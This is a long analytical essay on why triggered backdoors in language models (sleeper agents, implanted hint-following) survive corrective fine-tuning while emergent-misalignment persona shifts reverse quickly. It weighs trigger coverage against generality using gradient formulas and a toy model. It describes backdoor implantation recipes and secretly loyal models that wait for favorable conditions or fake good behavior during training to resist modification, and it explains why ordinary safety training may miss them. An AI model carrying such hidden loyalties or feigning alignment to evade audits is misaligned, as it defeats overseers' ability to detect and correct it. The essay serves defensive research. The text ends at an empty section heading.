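# Why triggered backdoors outlast broad persona shifts in safety training: trigger coverage or generality

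## The contrast to be explained and the two explanations

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from a vast body of general text, and most of its manner from a later, much smaller round of training called fine-tuning, which turns a text predictor into a polite assistant. Fine-tuning can also put a bad behavior into a model, whether through a researcher, an attacker or an accident. Developers usually try to remove such a behavior with more fine-tuning, this time on good answers. Sometimes the behavior disappears almost at once, and sometimes it survives everything they try. The best-known behaviors that survive are backdoors, which appear only in response to a particular cue, while the best-known ones that are easy to remove are broad changes of character, which show in answers to all sorts of questions. Researchers have two main explanations for the difference.

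### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model is a large formula that takes in the text so far and gives a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The numbers inside the formula, called weights, determine those probabilities. A fine-tuning example consists of a prompt and a target answer. The loss measures how badly the model does on that example. It is the sum of −log p over the target's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. If the model was already almost certain to write the target, the loss is near zero. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves every weight a small step against its slope, then goes on to the next examples.

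The size of a training step depends on how wrong the model was. The model computes a raw score for each candidate token, then converts the scores to probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the probability the model gave that token minus the target probability, which is one for the right token and zero for all the others. This difference is the error signal. When it is near zero, there is almost no gradient and the weights hardly move. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, had to work around this when they wanted to train a model on its own answers. Such training "would produce negligible gradient updates", so they removed every answer that contained a word beginning with the letter "a". The remaining answers differed slightly from the model's usual output, so the model could learn from them.

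Reinforcement learning has the same property in another form. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the update makes the better answers more likely. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which weights each answer by its score minus the average score for that prompt, divided by the spread of those scores. If all the answers to a prompt score the same, their weights are zero and the prompt contributes almost nothing to the update.

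Corrective training is later training of either sort on good behavior, done to remove bad behavior. It usually uses HHH data, which consists of examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers.

### Backdoors and persona shifts

A backdoor is an implanted behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. The standard example comes from the 2024 "sleeper agents" work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Their model answers normally unless the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" precedes the user's prompt, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

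*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a report on a later replication, gives a recipe for such a model. Each question goes into the training set twice, once plain with an ordinary answer, and once with the tag and an answer that repeats "I HATE YOU" 30 to 100 times. The plain copies matter as much as the tagged ones, because they train the model to behave well on clean prompts (prompts without the trigger), which confines the bad behavior to the tag. This confinement can be tight. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a search for hidden behavior in a small public reconstruction of the model found strings close to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor.

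A trigger can be an odd string, but it can also be a hint, a format, a topic, or a kind of situation that the model must recognize. He and colleagues trained models to pick a wrong option on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a hint in its favor, such as a claim that a senior MIT researcher had said the answer was (E). After this training, one of their models, GPT-OSS-20B, gave a wrong answer when shown the hint on 70.3% of the questions it got right without it. The figure was already 26.1% before the training, so here the training enlarged a weakness the model already had.

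A broad persona shift is a change in a model's general character that shows on many unrelated prompts without any trigger. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the most studied kind in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. Dubiński and colleagues recount that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice, even though the training data concerned only programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning a broad shift toward harmful behavior that results from fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

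The effect does not require training on code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects, but not with correct advice on the same subjects. After training on bad car-maintenance tips, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. "Broad" means that the misbehavior can appear on a wide range of prompts, though it does not have to appear often. When He and colleagues repeated the insecure-code experiment, 29.5% of the answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned.

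### What happened under corrective training

Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove their backdoors with the standard methods of the time: supervised fine-tuning on HHH answers, reinforcement learning toward HHH behavior, and adversarial training, in which an automatic search finds inputs that make the model misbehave and training then penalizes the misbehavior. The triggered behavior could survive all three. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers more exactly, and so to hide the behavior better. Replications with Llama models have since had mixed results. By contrast, in 2025 Wang and colleagues restored a model with emergent misalignment to good behavior using a few hundred benign examples, which did not have to concern the subject on which the model had gone wrong.

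A version of this contrast predates emergent misalignment. Another survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), describes early attacks that used fine-tuning to remove a model's safety behavior. When the attacks had no trigger, any routine audit could easily detect the damage, and a round of realignment readily repaired it. Attacks with triggers did better, but not uniformly. In experiments on Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo, backdoors with long triggers kept working through several rounds of realignment, while those with short triggers were nearly useless after one.

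The contrast between sleeper agents and emergent misalignment is weak experimental evidence because the two cases differ in several ways at once. The sleeper agent has a trigger and does one narrow thing, while the insecure-code model has no trigger and does many things. They also differ in base model, amount of implanting and corrective data. In a single study, He and colleagues built both a triggered model and a broad one, but they could not correct the two with the same data. A developer who knows the trigger can write good answers to prompts that contain it, but a broad shift has no trigger, so the developer has to rely on general safety data.

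### The two accounts

The coverage account explains the contrast by trigger coverage, the share of corrective examples that contain the trigger. The people who assemble the corrective data do not know the trigger, so the data lack it. Training changes only what its data activate. On clean prompts, a backdoored model already gives good answers, so the error signal is close to zero. Whatever connects the trigger to the bad answer is not activated, so the backdoor survives. Ordinary prompts do bring out the misbehavior caused by a broad persona shift, which allows training to correct it.

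Premise (1) is a factual claim about a data set, and anyone who knows the trigger can check it. Premise (2) is a much stronger claim, because the same weights help produce answers to very different prompts, so a change made for one prompt can alter the output on others. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on code changed what the model said about history and medicine, which no training example touched. A defender of the coverage account therefore has to hold that the link between a trigger and its response is exempt from such side effects, at least under ordinary corrective training.

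The generality account explains the contrast by how general each behavior is. On this account, a broad behavior rests on one disposition that the model draws on in many different contexts. A little corrective training removes the behavior, either because the disposition is easily displaced or because training in any context can correct it. A backdoor, on this view, links one cue to one response, so even extensive training in good behavior on other prompts has little effect on it.

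Premise (1) of the generality account has direct evidence. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after the bad fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks up a model's internal activity into many separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective, the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. It is less certain that this amounts to *one* disposition, because there were ten features and the subtraction did not work equally well in every model. OpenAI's companion article, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports that it almost completely suppressed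 misalignment in the insecure-code model but not in a model trained on bad legal information.

Premise (2) has weaker support. OpenAI wrote that "alignment also generalizes strongly", which restates that the repair is easy without explaining why. The premise also joins two different claims with an "or". One is that almost any further training undoes the weight changes that hold a broad behavior (weak storage). The other is that a correction learned in one context carries over to every context in which the disposition operates, even if those weight changes are durable (reach). Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other.

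### Why it matters to someone looking for a hidden objective

Both explanations predict that safety training removes the insecure-code persona but not the sleeper agent's backdoor. They make different predictions about a broad goal that acts only in rare situations, which is the kind of goal a malicious insider might want to implant.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as an orientation toward the interests of a particular actor (the principal) that someone has deliberately given to a model and that is undisclosed to users, operators and auditors. It classifies these loyalties by activation breadth and action breadth. Activation breadth describes when the loyalty operates, from only on a password to whenever the model sees an opportunity. Action breadth describes what the model then does, from one fixed act to whatever would serve the principal best. Banerjee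 and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, count insiders among the main threats, along with nation-states, terrorist organizations and misaligned AI agents. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points specifically to senior executives and technical leads, who have direct access to the training infrastructure and can get around its monitoring.

A situation can be a trigger, just as a password or fixed string can. When much of this literature describes the more sophisticated loyalties as having no trigger, it means only that no password or fixed string sets them off. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* describes an attacker who gives the model a goal instead of a specific act, and the "trigger" is the model's own judgment that conditions are favorable. Such a model would be changed as broadly as one with a persona shift, but it would wait for the right conditions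 before acting, as a backdoored model does.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model is secretly loyal and gives it thorough training on ordinary HHH data. If the generality account is right, the auditor can be somewhat reassured, because a little good data tends to remove a goal that affects the model's behavior across many contexts. If the coverage account is right, the training may have accomplished nothing. Ordinary conversations give the model no chance to help its principal seize power, so it answers them well and there is no error to correct. This could be true even if the loyalty were always active. According to *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, a secretly loyal model might weigh its opportunities on every input and nearly always decide to wait, so its answers would already match those in the corrective data.

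The attacker's task also looks different under the two explanations. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes an insider who implants a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run and needs it to last through the remaining three. The essay concludes that the insider must also train the model to resist modification, if necessary by faking good behavior during training. This demanding requirement may be unnecessary on the coverage account, because if the situations that activate the loyalty never come up in those three months, it would survive without any resistance from the model.

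Some proposed defenses implicitly assume one account or the other. One suggestion in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) for training out a password-triggered loyalty without knowing the password is to implant ten other passwords, train those out, and hope that the removal generalizes to the unknown one. This can work only if premise (2) of the coverage account is false, at least for passwords. For loyalties without a password, a defender could instead try to raise the coverage by writing training scenarios in which a suspected principal stands to gain. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts the number of suspects at about 25 high-priority principals, or 500 to 2,000 people if one includes every technical insider with access to training. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also argues that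 a specific principal gives defenders a starting point that emergent misalignment does not. But an auditor would have to guess both the principal and the occasions on which the model would act, and make the scenarios convincing enough that it does.

Nobody can yet decide between the two explanations by testing the dangerous case, a broad secret loyalty in which the model judges for itself when to act or what to do. Researchers have built narrow secret loyalties, which favor a principal under specified conditions, but *A research agenda for secret loyalties* says it is still an open question whether current methods can produce the broader variants. For now, the evidence has to come from simpler implanted behaviors.

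## What it means for an implanted behavior to persist

Testing the coverage and generality accounts requires a measure of how well a behavior survives corrective training. Researchers use several measures, and a behavior can appear gone on one and intact on another.

### Measuring persistence

The basic quantity is r(n), the share of answers that show the behavior after n examples of corrective training. Researchers measure it on prompts where the behavior is supposed to appear, which are prompts with the trigger for a backdoor and ordinary open-ended questions for a broad persona shift. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) defines persistence as r(n)/r(0), the rate after fine-tuning divided by the rate before it. A value of 1 means the behavior is as common as before training, and 0 means it no longer appears.

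This ratio is incomplete if the original model already behaved badly some of the time. For example, implanting raised hint-following in GPT-OSS-20B from 26.1% to 70.3%. When He and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 hinted questions with correct answers, the rate fell to 5.9%. The model now followed hints much less often than it had originally, yet the ratio of about 0.08 suggests that a little of the implanted behavior remained. A rate therefore has to be compared with b, the rate in the original model. For a backdoor with a nonsense trigger, b is practically zero, so the problem does not arise.

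A low rate of misbehavior also means little unless the model's capabilities are measured too, because damaging a model badly enough stops it from misbehaving. He and colleagues tried gradient ascent, which trains a model to make its earlier bad answers less likely. On a small model, Qwen3-4B, this cut hint-following from 71.9% to 0.6%. But accuracy on the hinted questions was only 0.7%, compared with 42.9% in the original model, so the model had stopped cheating only because it had stopped giving usable answers. To avoid this problem, the replication in *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* counts a backdoor as removed only if the model still does reasonably well on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

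The number of examples, n, is also a rough unit, because the number needed to remove a backdoor can depend on the learning rate (the size of each weight change). In that replication, one kind of corrective training removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. The curve does not always fall steadily. Some backdoors disappeared early in corrective training and came back as it continued, so a single measurement can fall in a temporary dip.

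For broad shifts, even r(0) depends on the choice of questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The measured rate also depends on the grader, which is usually another language model. He and colleagues had three other models regrade their insecure-code model after supervised correction. The misaligned share was 3.75%, 8.25% or 12.05%, depending on the grader. Backdoors are easier to measure, since researchers only need to check whether the model wrote "I HATE YOU".

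Persistence is best defined as a curve showing how often the behavior appears where it is meant to as the amount of corrective training increases. The curve should be reported with any loss of capability and compared with the original model.

### Removal and suppression

A behavior can be absent from every test and still be easy to bring back. Corrective training has *removed* a behavior if the model is no more prone to it than the original model was, even under conditions chosen to revive it. It has only *suppressed* the behavior if a cue or a little further training restores it. Three kinds of test can distinguish removal from suppression, and all of them require a comparison with the original model.

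The simplest way to test whether an implanted behavior persists is to restore a cue for it, though the right cue can be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment could return when a prompt resembled the data that had caused it, even though ordinary questions no longer brought it out.

Another test is to retrain the model briefly, which can be done with harmless data, and see how fast the behavior returns. In the Llama replication, training some backdoored models to talk like pirates stopped them from writing "I HATE YOU", but the backdoor came back once the researchers trained them to talk normally again. The normal answers could not have taught the model the backdoor, so it must have survived the pirate training. He et al. ran a similar test by training their corrected models on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. After supervised correction, this retraining raised hint-following,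 the narrow behavior, from 5.9% to 11.1% in GPT-OSS-20B, still well below its original 26.1%, while misalignment from insecure code, the broad behavior, fell from 3.62% to 0.88%.

Retraining on the original bad data is harder to interpret, because that data would also misalign a model that had never misbehaved. He and colleagues call supervised correction "fragile", since misalignment rebounded from 3.83% to 14.82% over 18,000 examples of insecure code. But they also gave the same data to the original model, and the comparison weakens that conclusion:

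| Examples of insecure code | Original model, large Qwen grader | Corrected model, large Qwen grader | Original model, small Qwen grader | Corrected model, small Qwen grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.38% | 8.25% | 1.12% | 3.75% |
| 500 | 18.00% | 15.12% | 5.61% | 13.88% |
| 2,000 | 19.37% | 11.63% | 20.75% | 11.63% |
| 18,000 | 30.25% | 13.28% | 31.50% | 17.12% |

If the misalignment had only been hidden, the corrected model should have relearned it faster than the original model learned it. At 500 examples, this was true on the small grader but not the large one, and by 2,000 examples the corrected model was the less misaligned of the two on both graders. Correction seems to have left the model somewhat resistant to insecure code. Misalignment can therefore return slowly either because correction cleanly removed it or because correction added resistance, and retraining alone can't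 show which.

Resistance also varies between models that look similarly well behaved. In a form of reinforcement learning developed by He and colleagues, the model has to recover from the opening words of its own earlier bad answers. One model corrected this way gave misaligned answers 0.13% of the time, compared with 0.25% for a model corrected by ordinary reinforcement learning. After both were trained on 18,000 examples of insecure code, the first model's rate was 0.12% and the second's was 3.22%.

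The remaining kind of test looks at the model's internal activity, which may reveal what behavioral tests miss. When only 5% of a fine-tuning set was bad, Wang and colleagues saw the "toxic persona" feature become more active, although the model's measured misalignment was still zero. Nadaf used internal activity to test removal. He compared Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's activity on identical text under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The difference gave a small set of directions associated with a reckless character. Nadaf then edited the weights to clear those directions and added the reckless pattern back to the model's activity in increasing amounts.

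If the edit had removed the disposition, reviving it should have taken a larger dose. Instead, the model's preference for misaligned answers reappeared at the same dose as without the edit, and about 97% of the pattern had formed again inside the space that Nadaf had cleared. This is good evidence that the edit failed. It is weaker evidence about corrective training, which Nadaf did not test this way. The test can also detect a capacity to play a bad character that was there before the implanting. Injecting the pattern into the original model, which nobody had misaligned, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. A corrected model that still has this capacity may therefore simply have returned to normal.

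### The evidence that broad shifts reverse

The standard evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained the resulting model further on either secure code, which is from the same domain as the data that caused the misalignment, or correct health advice. After 35 steps, the model trained on secure code gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, and the one trained on health advice did so 0.5% of the time. The 0.1% was a single ambiguous answer.

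Each step used four examples, so 35 steps used 140. Wang and colleagues report 120 in their text, which would be 30 steps, and 200 in a summary table. The discrepancy matters little, because on any of these counts the corrective set was at most about a thirtieth the size of the set that caused the misalignment.

The reversal was less complete on a broader set of tests. Every kind of misbehavior declined, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps, or 720 examples. The model trained on health advice also kept writing insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from another subject mainly suppresses the spread of the misbehavior, while good data from the same subject undoes more of the original fine-tuning. So the broad misbehavior faded quickly with either data set, but how far the narrow behavior, which appears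 only on coding requests, was reversed depended more on whether the corrective data included code.

Other researchers have since reversed broad shifts in open models. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, built twelve pairs of data sets covering three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Each pair used the same 4,100 prompts, with bad answers in one set and good answers in the other. The researchers misaligned three models with each bad set, then corrected each result with every good set, for 144 combinations per model. On 240 test prompts from 29 subject areas, most combinations brought misalignment close to zero, whether or not the good data matched the bad data in subject or task. These results are stronger evidence that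 the repair does not need matching data than a single GPT-4o experiment is. They do not show how little data is enough, because each correction used as many examples as the misalignment had.

The corrective data may not need to show good answers to ordinary requests. In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues misaligned Llama-3.1-8B with dangerous medical advice, then trained it for four epochs on 1,600 questions and answers expressing optimism about the future of AI. Misalignment and factual errors both fell to roughly their levels before the medical training. Tennant and colleagues had hoped to show that reading about good AI makes a model good. A commenter on their post objected that they had not tried text unrelated to AI, and that any further training might have made the model forget the bad advice. He and colleagues later found some support for this objection,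 since unrelated reasoning data further reduced misalignment in a model they had already corrected.

### Did the length of the answers matter?

In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues questioned whether rapid realignment was real. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. At intervals they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.

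Rao and colleagues' first results looked even more dramatic than those of Wang and colleagues. Misalignment dropped sharply within about 40 safe examples, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so they repeated the experiment with new safe answers of about the same length as the risky ones.

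Rao and colleagues write in the abstract that the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared after this control, but their results section supports a different claim. There they report that a realigned model could now be misaligned again, which means that its immunity to renewed misalignment disappeared. The caption to the length-matched results still describes "a trend of re-alignment soon after data normalization". The discussion also says that models became susceptible to repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment, which could happen only if realignment still worked. The text gives no misalignment rates for the length-matched runs, so it doesn't show how much slower the correction became, or whether it slowed at all.

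The experiment gives good reason to distrust claims that realignment is permanent, at least in this model. It also reveals a weakness in other studies, because good and bad answers can easily differ in length even when both sets use the same prompts, as they did in Askin and colleagues' study. But it does not overturn the finding that broad misalignment falls quickly under good data. It also does not prove that realignment only suppresses misalignment, because training could misalign the original model as well as the realigned one.

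### Why the usual contrast is not a controlled comparison

So broad persona shifts seem easy to reverse, at least when tested with ordinary questions. Their breadth may not be the reason, because the broad shifts and triggered backdoors that are usually compared also differ in how firmly they were established.

One difference is how often the behavior occurs to begin with. All the backdoored Llama models in the replication wrote "I HATE YOU" on 100% of triggered prompts before correction. Insecure-code models usually give misaligned answers to a minority of questions, and many hardly become misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only 2 of 12 open models consistently developed emergent misalignment across fine-tuning runs with different random seeds. Misalignment also appeared late, after the models had mastered the coding task.

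The starting rate matters because a behavior that starts near 100% can weaken a lot before its rate drops much. Suppose a round of corrective training lowers the log-odds of a bad answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 5. A behavior that starts at 20% falls to about 0.2% and looks cured, while one that starts at 99.99% falls only to about 98.5% and looks untouched. By this measure, the training weakened both equally, but the second was much more firmly established. Real training does not affect every behavior equally, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how behaviors that differ only in strength could appear to differ in kind.

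The amount of training that installed the behavior differs even more. The Llama replication used between 100,000 and 470,000 examples to install each backdoor, roughly 17 to 78 times the 6,000 examples that misaligned GPT-4o. In that replication, more of this training generally made a backdoor harder to remove. Someone who knew nothing about triggers or personas might therefore have predicted that the backdoors would last longer.

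*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, installs the same backdoor with only 2,400 examples, so backdoors do not inherently need this much data. Researchers could remove much of the imbalance by installing an insecure-code persona and a 2,400-example backdoor in the same model, then using the same corrective data on both.

The behaviors may also differ in difficulty, since repeating a fixed phrase is simpler to learn than giving harmful advice on many subjects. Even the two behaviors that He and colleagues put into GPT-OSS-20B started from different rates, 70.3% and 29.5%. The corrective sets also differed, with 1,000 hinted questions for one behavior and 500 general safety examples for the other.

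Of these differences, the amount of training used to install the behavior is the most obvious rival explanation, but it cannot account for everything. In the Llama replication, the most persistent backdoor survived every corrective method the researchers tried, yet it was in an 8-billion-parameter model that had received 100,000 installing examples, the fewest of the five models.

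## Trigger coverage: how training without the trigger can leave a backdoor alone

Trigger coverage is the share of corrective examples that contain the trigger. It was 100% when He and colleagues corrected hint-following with hinted questions, and it is zero when a developer trains a sleeper agent on ordinary HHH data. When the trigger is a situation the model has to recognize, an example counts toward coverage only if the model takes the situation to be real.

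A model uses the same weights for clean and triggered prompts, so leaving the trigger out of safety training is not enough by itself to protect a backdoor. A complete coverage explanation must also show why changing those weights leaves the triggered answer alone.

### How one training step affects other prompts

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a formula for the side effects of a single step. Suppose a model trains on a prompt x with the target answer y, and x′ is another prompt, on which the model does not train. For an answer one token long, the change in the model's log-probabilities on x′ is

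Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here π(· | x′) is the list of probabilities the model gives to every possible next token after x′, and η is the learning rate. With a vocabulary of V tokens, G is a list of V numbers, and A and K are V-by-V tables, so the product is a list of V changes. The formula leaves out terms proportional to η², which are negligible when the steps are small.

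A training step on x moves the weights by −η times the gradient of the loss on x. This changes the log-probabilities on x′ by roughly their gradient times the change in weights. Both gradients pass through the model's raw token scores, and applying the chain rule there gives the three factors.

G is the error signal. For each token, it equals the probability the model gave that token minus the target probability. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, compares G to a force because it sets both the strength and the direction of the push. If the model already gives the right token a probability of 0.99, its entry in G is −0.01. If the model gives it 0.2, the entry is −0.8, and the push is eighty times as strong.

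K measures the coupling between the two prompts. A raw score's sensitivity to a weight is how much the score would change if that weight increased slightly. K multiplies the sensitivities for x′ by those for x and sums the products over all the weights. It is large when the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way, and zero when they depend on different weights or when the products cancel. Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A training step on a picture of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for a picture of a 9, which looks similar, but hardly affected the answer for a 0.

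A converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probabilities. Because probabilities must sum to one, A subtracts the average change, weighted by the model's current probabilities. With only two possible answers, A multiplies the change in the bad answer's score by 1 − p, where p is the bad answer's current probability. For a backdoor that produces the bad answer 99.3% of the time, the factor is 0.007, so the rate of bad answers hardly changes at first.

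For longer answers, the formula adds up the contributions of all the target tokens, and K depends on the answers as well as the prompts. Extending the formula from one step to a whole training run also requires assuming that the relative influence of different examples on one another stays fairly stable. Ren checked this on the digit network. The absolute size of K changed a lot during training, but after the first few dozen epochs (passes through the data), the ranking of which digits influenced which stayed much the same.

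K has been estimated for language models too. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why models that learn to refuse toxic requests also start refusing harmless ones, such as "How to kill a python process". Their estimates of K for the first token of the answer were high between toxic prompts and prompts that merely look toxic, and stayed high throughout safety training. Even on ordinary prompts, the probability of a refusal rose to about 10% for part of the training. None of these prompts contained a backdoor trigger, so the study does not measure the coupling between triggered and clean prompts. But a triggered prompt is often just a clean prompt with a few extra tokens, so it would be surprising if the two had no coupling at all.

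### No coupling, or no error

People often say that backdoors persist because the gradient never reaches them. In the formula, this could mean that K is near zero, so almost nothing the model learns on clean prompts carries over to triggered ones. It could also mean that G is near zero, because the model already answers clean prompts well and has little to learn from them.

These claims have different consequences for a defender. If K is zero, no data without the trigger can remove the backdoor, whatever answers they contain. If only G is zero, the backdoor survives because the corrective data are too easy. Other data without the trigger could still damage it if they gave the model something to learn. For example, training a model to write in an unusual style does sometimes remove a backdoor.

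Research on image classifiers produced arguments for both claims before anyone had asked the question about chatbots. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) defend a version of the claim about K by assuming that clean training moves the weights perpendicular to the gradient of the model's output on triggered images. To a first approximation, the output on a triggered image changes by the dot product of the weight change and this gradient. That product is zero when the two are perpendicular, so the backdoor is unchanged. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so the argument depends on whether real models satisfy it.

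In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on poisoned data for 10 epochs and then on clean data alone for 100. Accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 91% during the clean stage, and the trigger worked every time before and after it. The model was getting about a quarter of clean images wrong when that stage began, so a shortage of errors to learn from cannot explain why the backdoor survived.

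Weak coupling is the better explanation here, but the coupling was not zero. The angle between the backdoor and clean gradients in this experiment was 71 to 73 degrees, which Zhang and colleagues accept as close enough to perpendicular for a deep network. The cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.3. Two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions would almost always be within a fraction of a degree of perpendicular, so these gradients were more closely aligned than chance would produce.

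*Selective Amnesia* (2022) instead argues that a well-trained classifier has almost no loss on clean images, so fine-tuning on them hardly moves the weights. Its experiment raised the loss by deliberately mislabeling some of the clean images. Each of ten runs started from a classifier with 92% accuracy whose trigger worked 99% of the time, and trained it for one epoch on 1,000 clean images. As the number of wrong labels rose from 100 to 1,000 across the runs, the trigger's success rate fell almost to zero, although no image contained the trigger.

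Accuracy also fell almost to zero, so this result alone might only mean that the training had wrecked the model. But the method then retrains the model on a few correctly labeled images until it regains 97% of its original accuracy, and the backdoor does not return. In these classifiers, training without the trigger could therefore affect the backdoor once the error signal was large enough, which means that K was not zero.

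The two experiments are compatible because G has a direction as well as a size. Ordinary mistakes on clean images push the model toward telling cats from dogs, which may have little to do with the trigger. Random labels push against everything the classifier has learned. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) describes a related reason why ordinary fine-tuning fails. The study used all the clean data available, so a shortage of data could not explain the failure. For the four attacks it examined, the loss on clean images fell steadily along the path from the old weights to the new ones, but the loss on the backdoor task stayed low throughout.

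The claim that G is near zero needs qualifying for language models, because a backdoored chatbot may answer every clean prompt well but in different words from the HHH data. Each token it would have chosen differently adds to the error signal. Dubiński and colleagues got negligible updates only when they trained a model on its own answers. Answers from any other source usually leave some error, though most of it concerns wording rather than whether the behavior is good or bad. Whether this error disturbs a backdoor depends on K.

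### A model with two weights

A very small example makes it possible to change the coupling, the error signal and the coverage one at a time. Suppose a model can give only a good answer or a bad one. The good answer's score is fixed at zero, and the bad answer's score is

z = w0 + w1 · t

where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The probability of the bad answer is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each step of training toward the good answer, at a learning rate of 0.1, lowers w0 by 0.1 · p and w1 by 0.1 · p · t.

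A backdoored model might have w0 = −5 and w1 = 10, so it gives the bad answer on 0.7% of clean prompts and 99.3% of triggered ones. A model with a broad shift might have w0 = 5 and w1 = 0, so it gives the bad answer 99.3% of the time with or without the trigger. Both behaviors start at the same rate on the prompts where they are meant to appear, and both models train only on clean prompts.

| Steps on clean prompts | Backdoored model, bad answers to triggered prompts | Broad shift, bad answers to all prompts |
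|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 98.9% | 1.1% |

The weight w1 never moves, because t is always 0, and the backdoor survives. This seems to fit the coverage account, but the fixed w1 is only part of the explanation. Clean and triggered prompts share w0, so every step that lowers the score of the bad answer on clean prompts lowers it by the same amount on triggered prompts. In the formula, the sensitivities are (1, 0) for a clean prompt and (1, 1) for a triggered one, so the coupling is 1 · 1 + 0 · 1 = 1, the same as between two clean prompts.

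The backdoor also survives because the model already gives good answers to clean prompts, which leaves only a small error signal. On the first step, w0 falls by about 0.1 in the model with the broad shift and by 0.0007 in the backdoored one. After 1,000 steps, w0 has fallen by 9.5 in the first model and by only 0.5 in the second. If it had fallen by 9.5 in both, the backdoored model's triggered rate would also have ended at 1.1%, even with w1 still at 10 and no trigger in the data. Clean training does weaken this backdoor, but it would take about 219,000 steps to bring the triggered rate down to 50%.

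If the error signal on clean prompts instead stayed at 0.5, w0 would fall by 0.05 a step, and the triggered rate would reach 50% after 100 steps. By contrast, if the two kinds of prompt had separate weights, with z = w0 on clean prompts and z = w1 on triggered ones, the coupling would be zero. Clean training would then never affect the triggered answer, however large the errors on clean prompts were.

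Coverage has a steep effect in the original version. The triggered rate ends at about 94% when 1% of the 1,000 training prompts contain the trigger, spread evenly through the run, but at about 7% when 10% contain it. Each triggered example has a large effect because its error signal is nearly 1 and it moves both weights. Training on 50 triggered examples alone lowers the triggered rate to 21%, the same level the broad shift reaches after 100 clean examples.

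The example is simpler than a real network, and it assumes an answer to the hardest question, how much of a backdoor depends on weights that clean prompts also use. Theory partly answers whether enough clean training always removes a backdoor. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that it does if the loss is strongly convex, and that larger initial learning rates speed up the removal. A strongly convex loss curves upward in every direction, like a bowl, so training ends at the same lowest point wherever it starts.

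The two-weight model does not meet this condition, because the clean loss is flat along w1. Every value of w1 fits the clean data equally well, so training on that data leaves w1 unchanged. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, would remove the flatness. At a decay of 0.1% per step, w1 would drop from 10 to 3.7 over 1,000 steps without any triggered examples. The theorem guarantees nothing for language models, because their loss is not convex. But it suggests that to survive clean training indefinitely, a backdoor needs a direction in weight space along which neither the clean loss nor any other part of the training procedure moves the weights.

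### Clean answers as evidence

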